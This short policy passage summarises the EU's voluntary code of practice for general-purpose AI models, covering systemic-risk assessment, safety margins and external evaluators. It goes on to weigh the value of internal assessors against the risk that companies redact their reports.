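The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers much of what a safety case contains. Providers of the most capable models must identify systemic risks, including loss of control, and test the model as part of an agent with tools. They then decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and restrict or withhold the model if any risk is unacceptable. The code gives independent external evaluators an important role, but requires their evaluations only at intervals.

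Assessors working inside a company could follow changes between those evaluations and check the company's argument against its internal records, instead of relying on the evidence it chose to publish. But if the company could redact the assessors' reports, other experts might be unable to check whether the evidence supported the conclusions.
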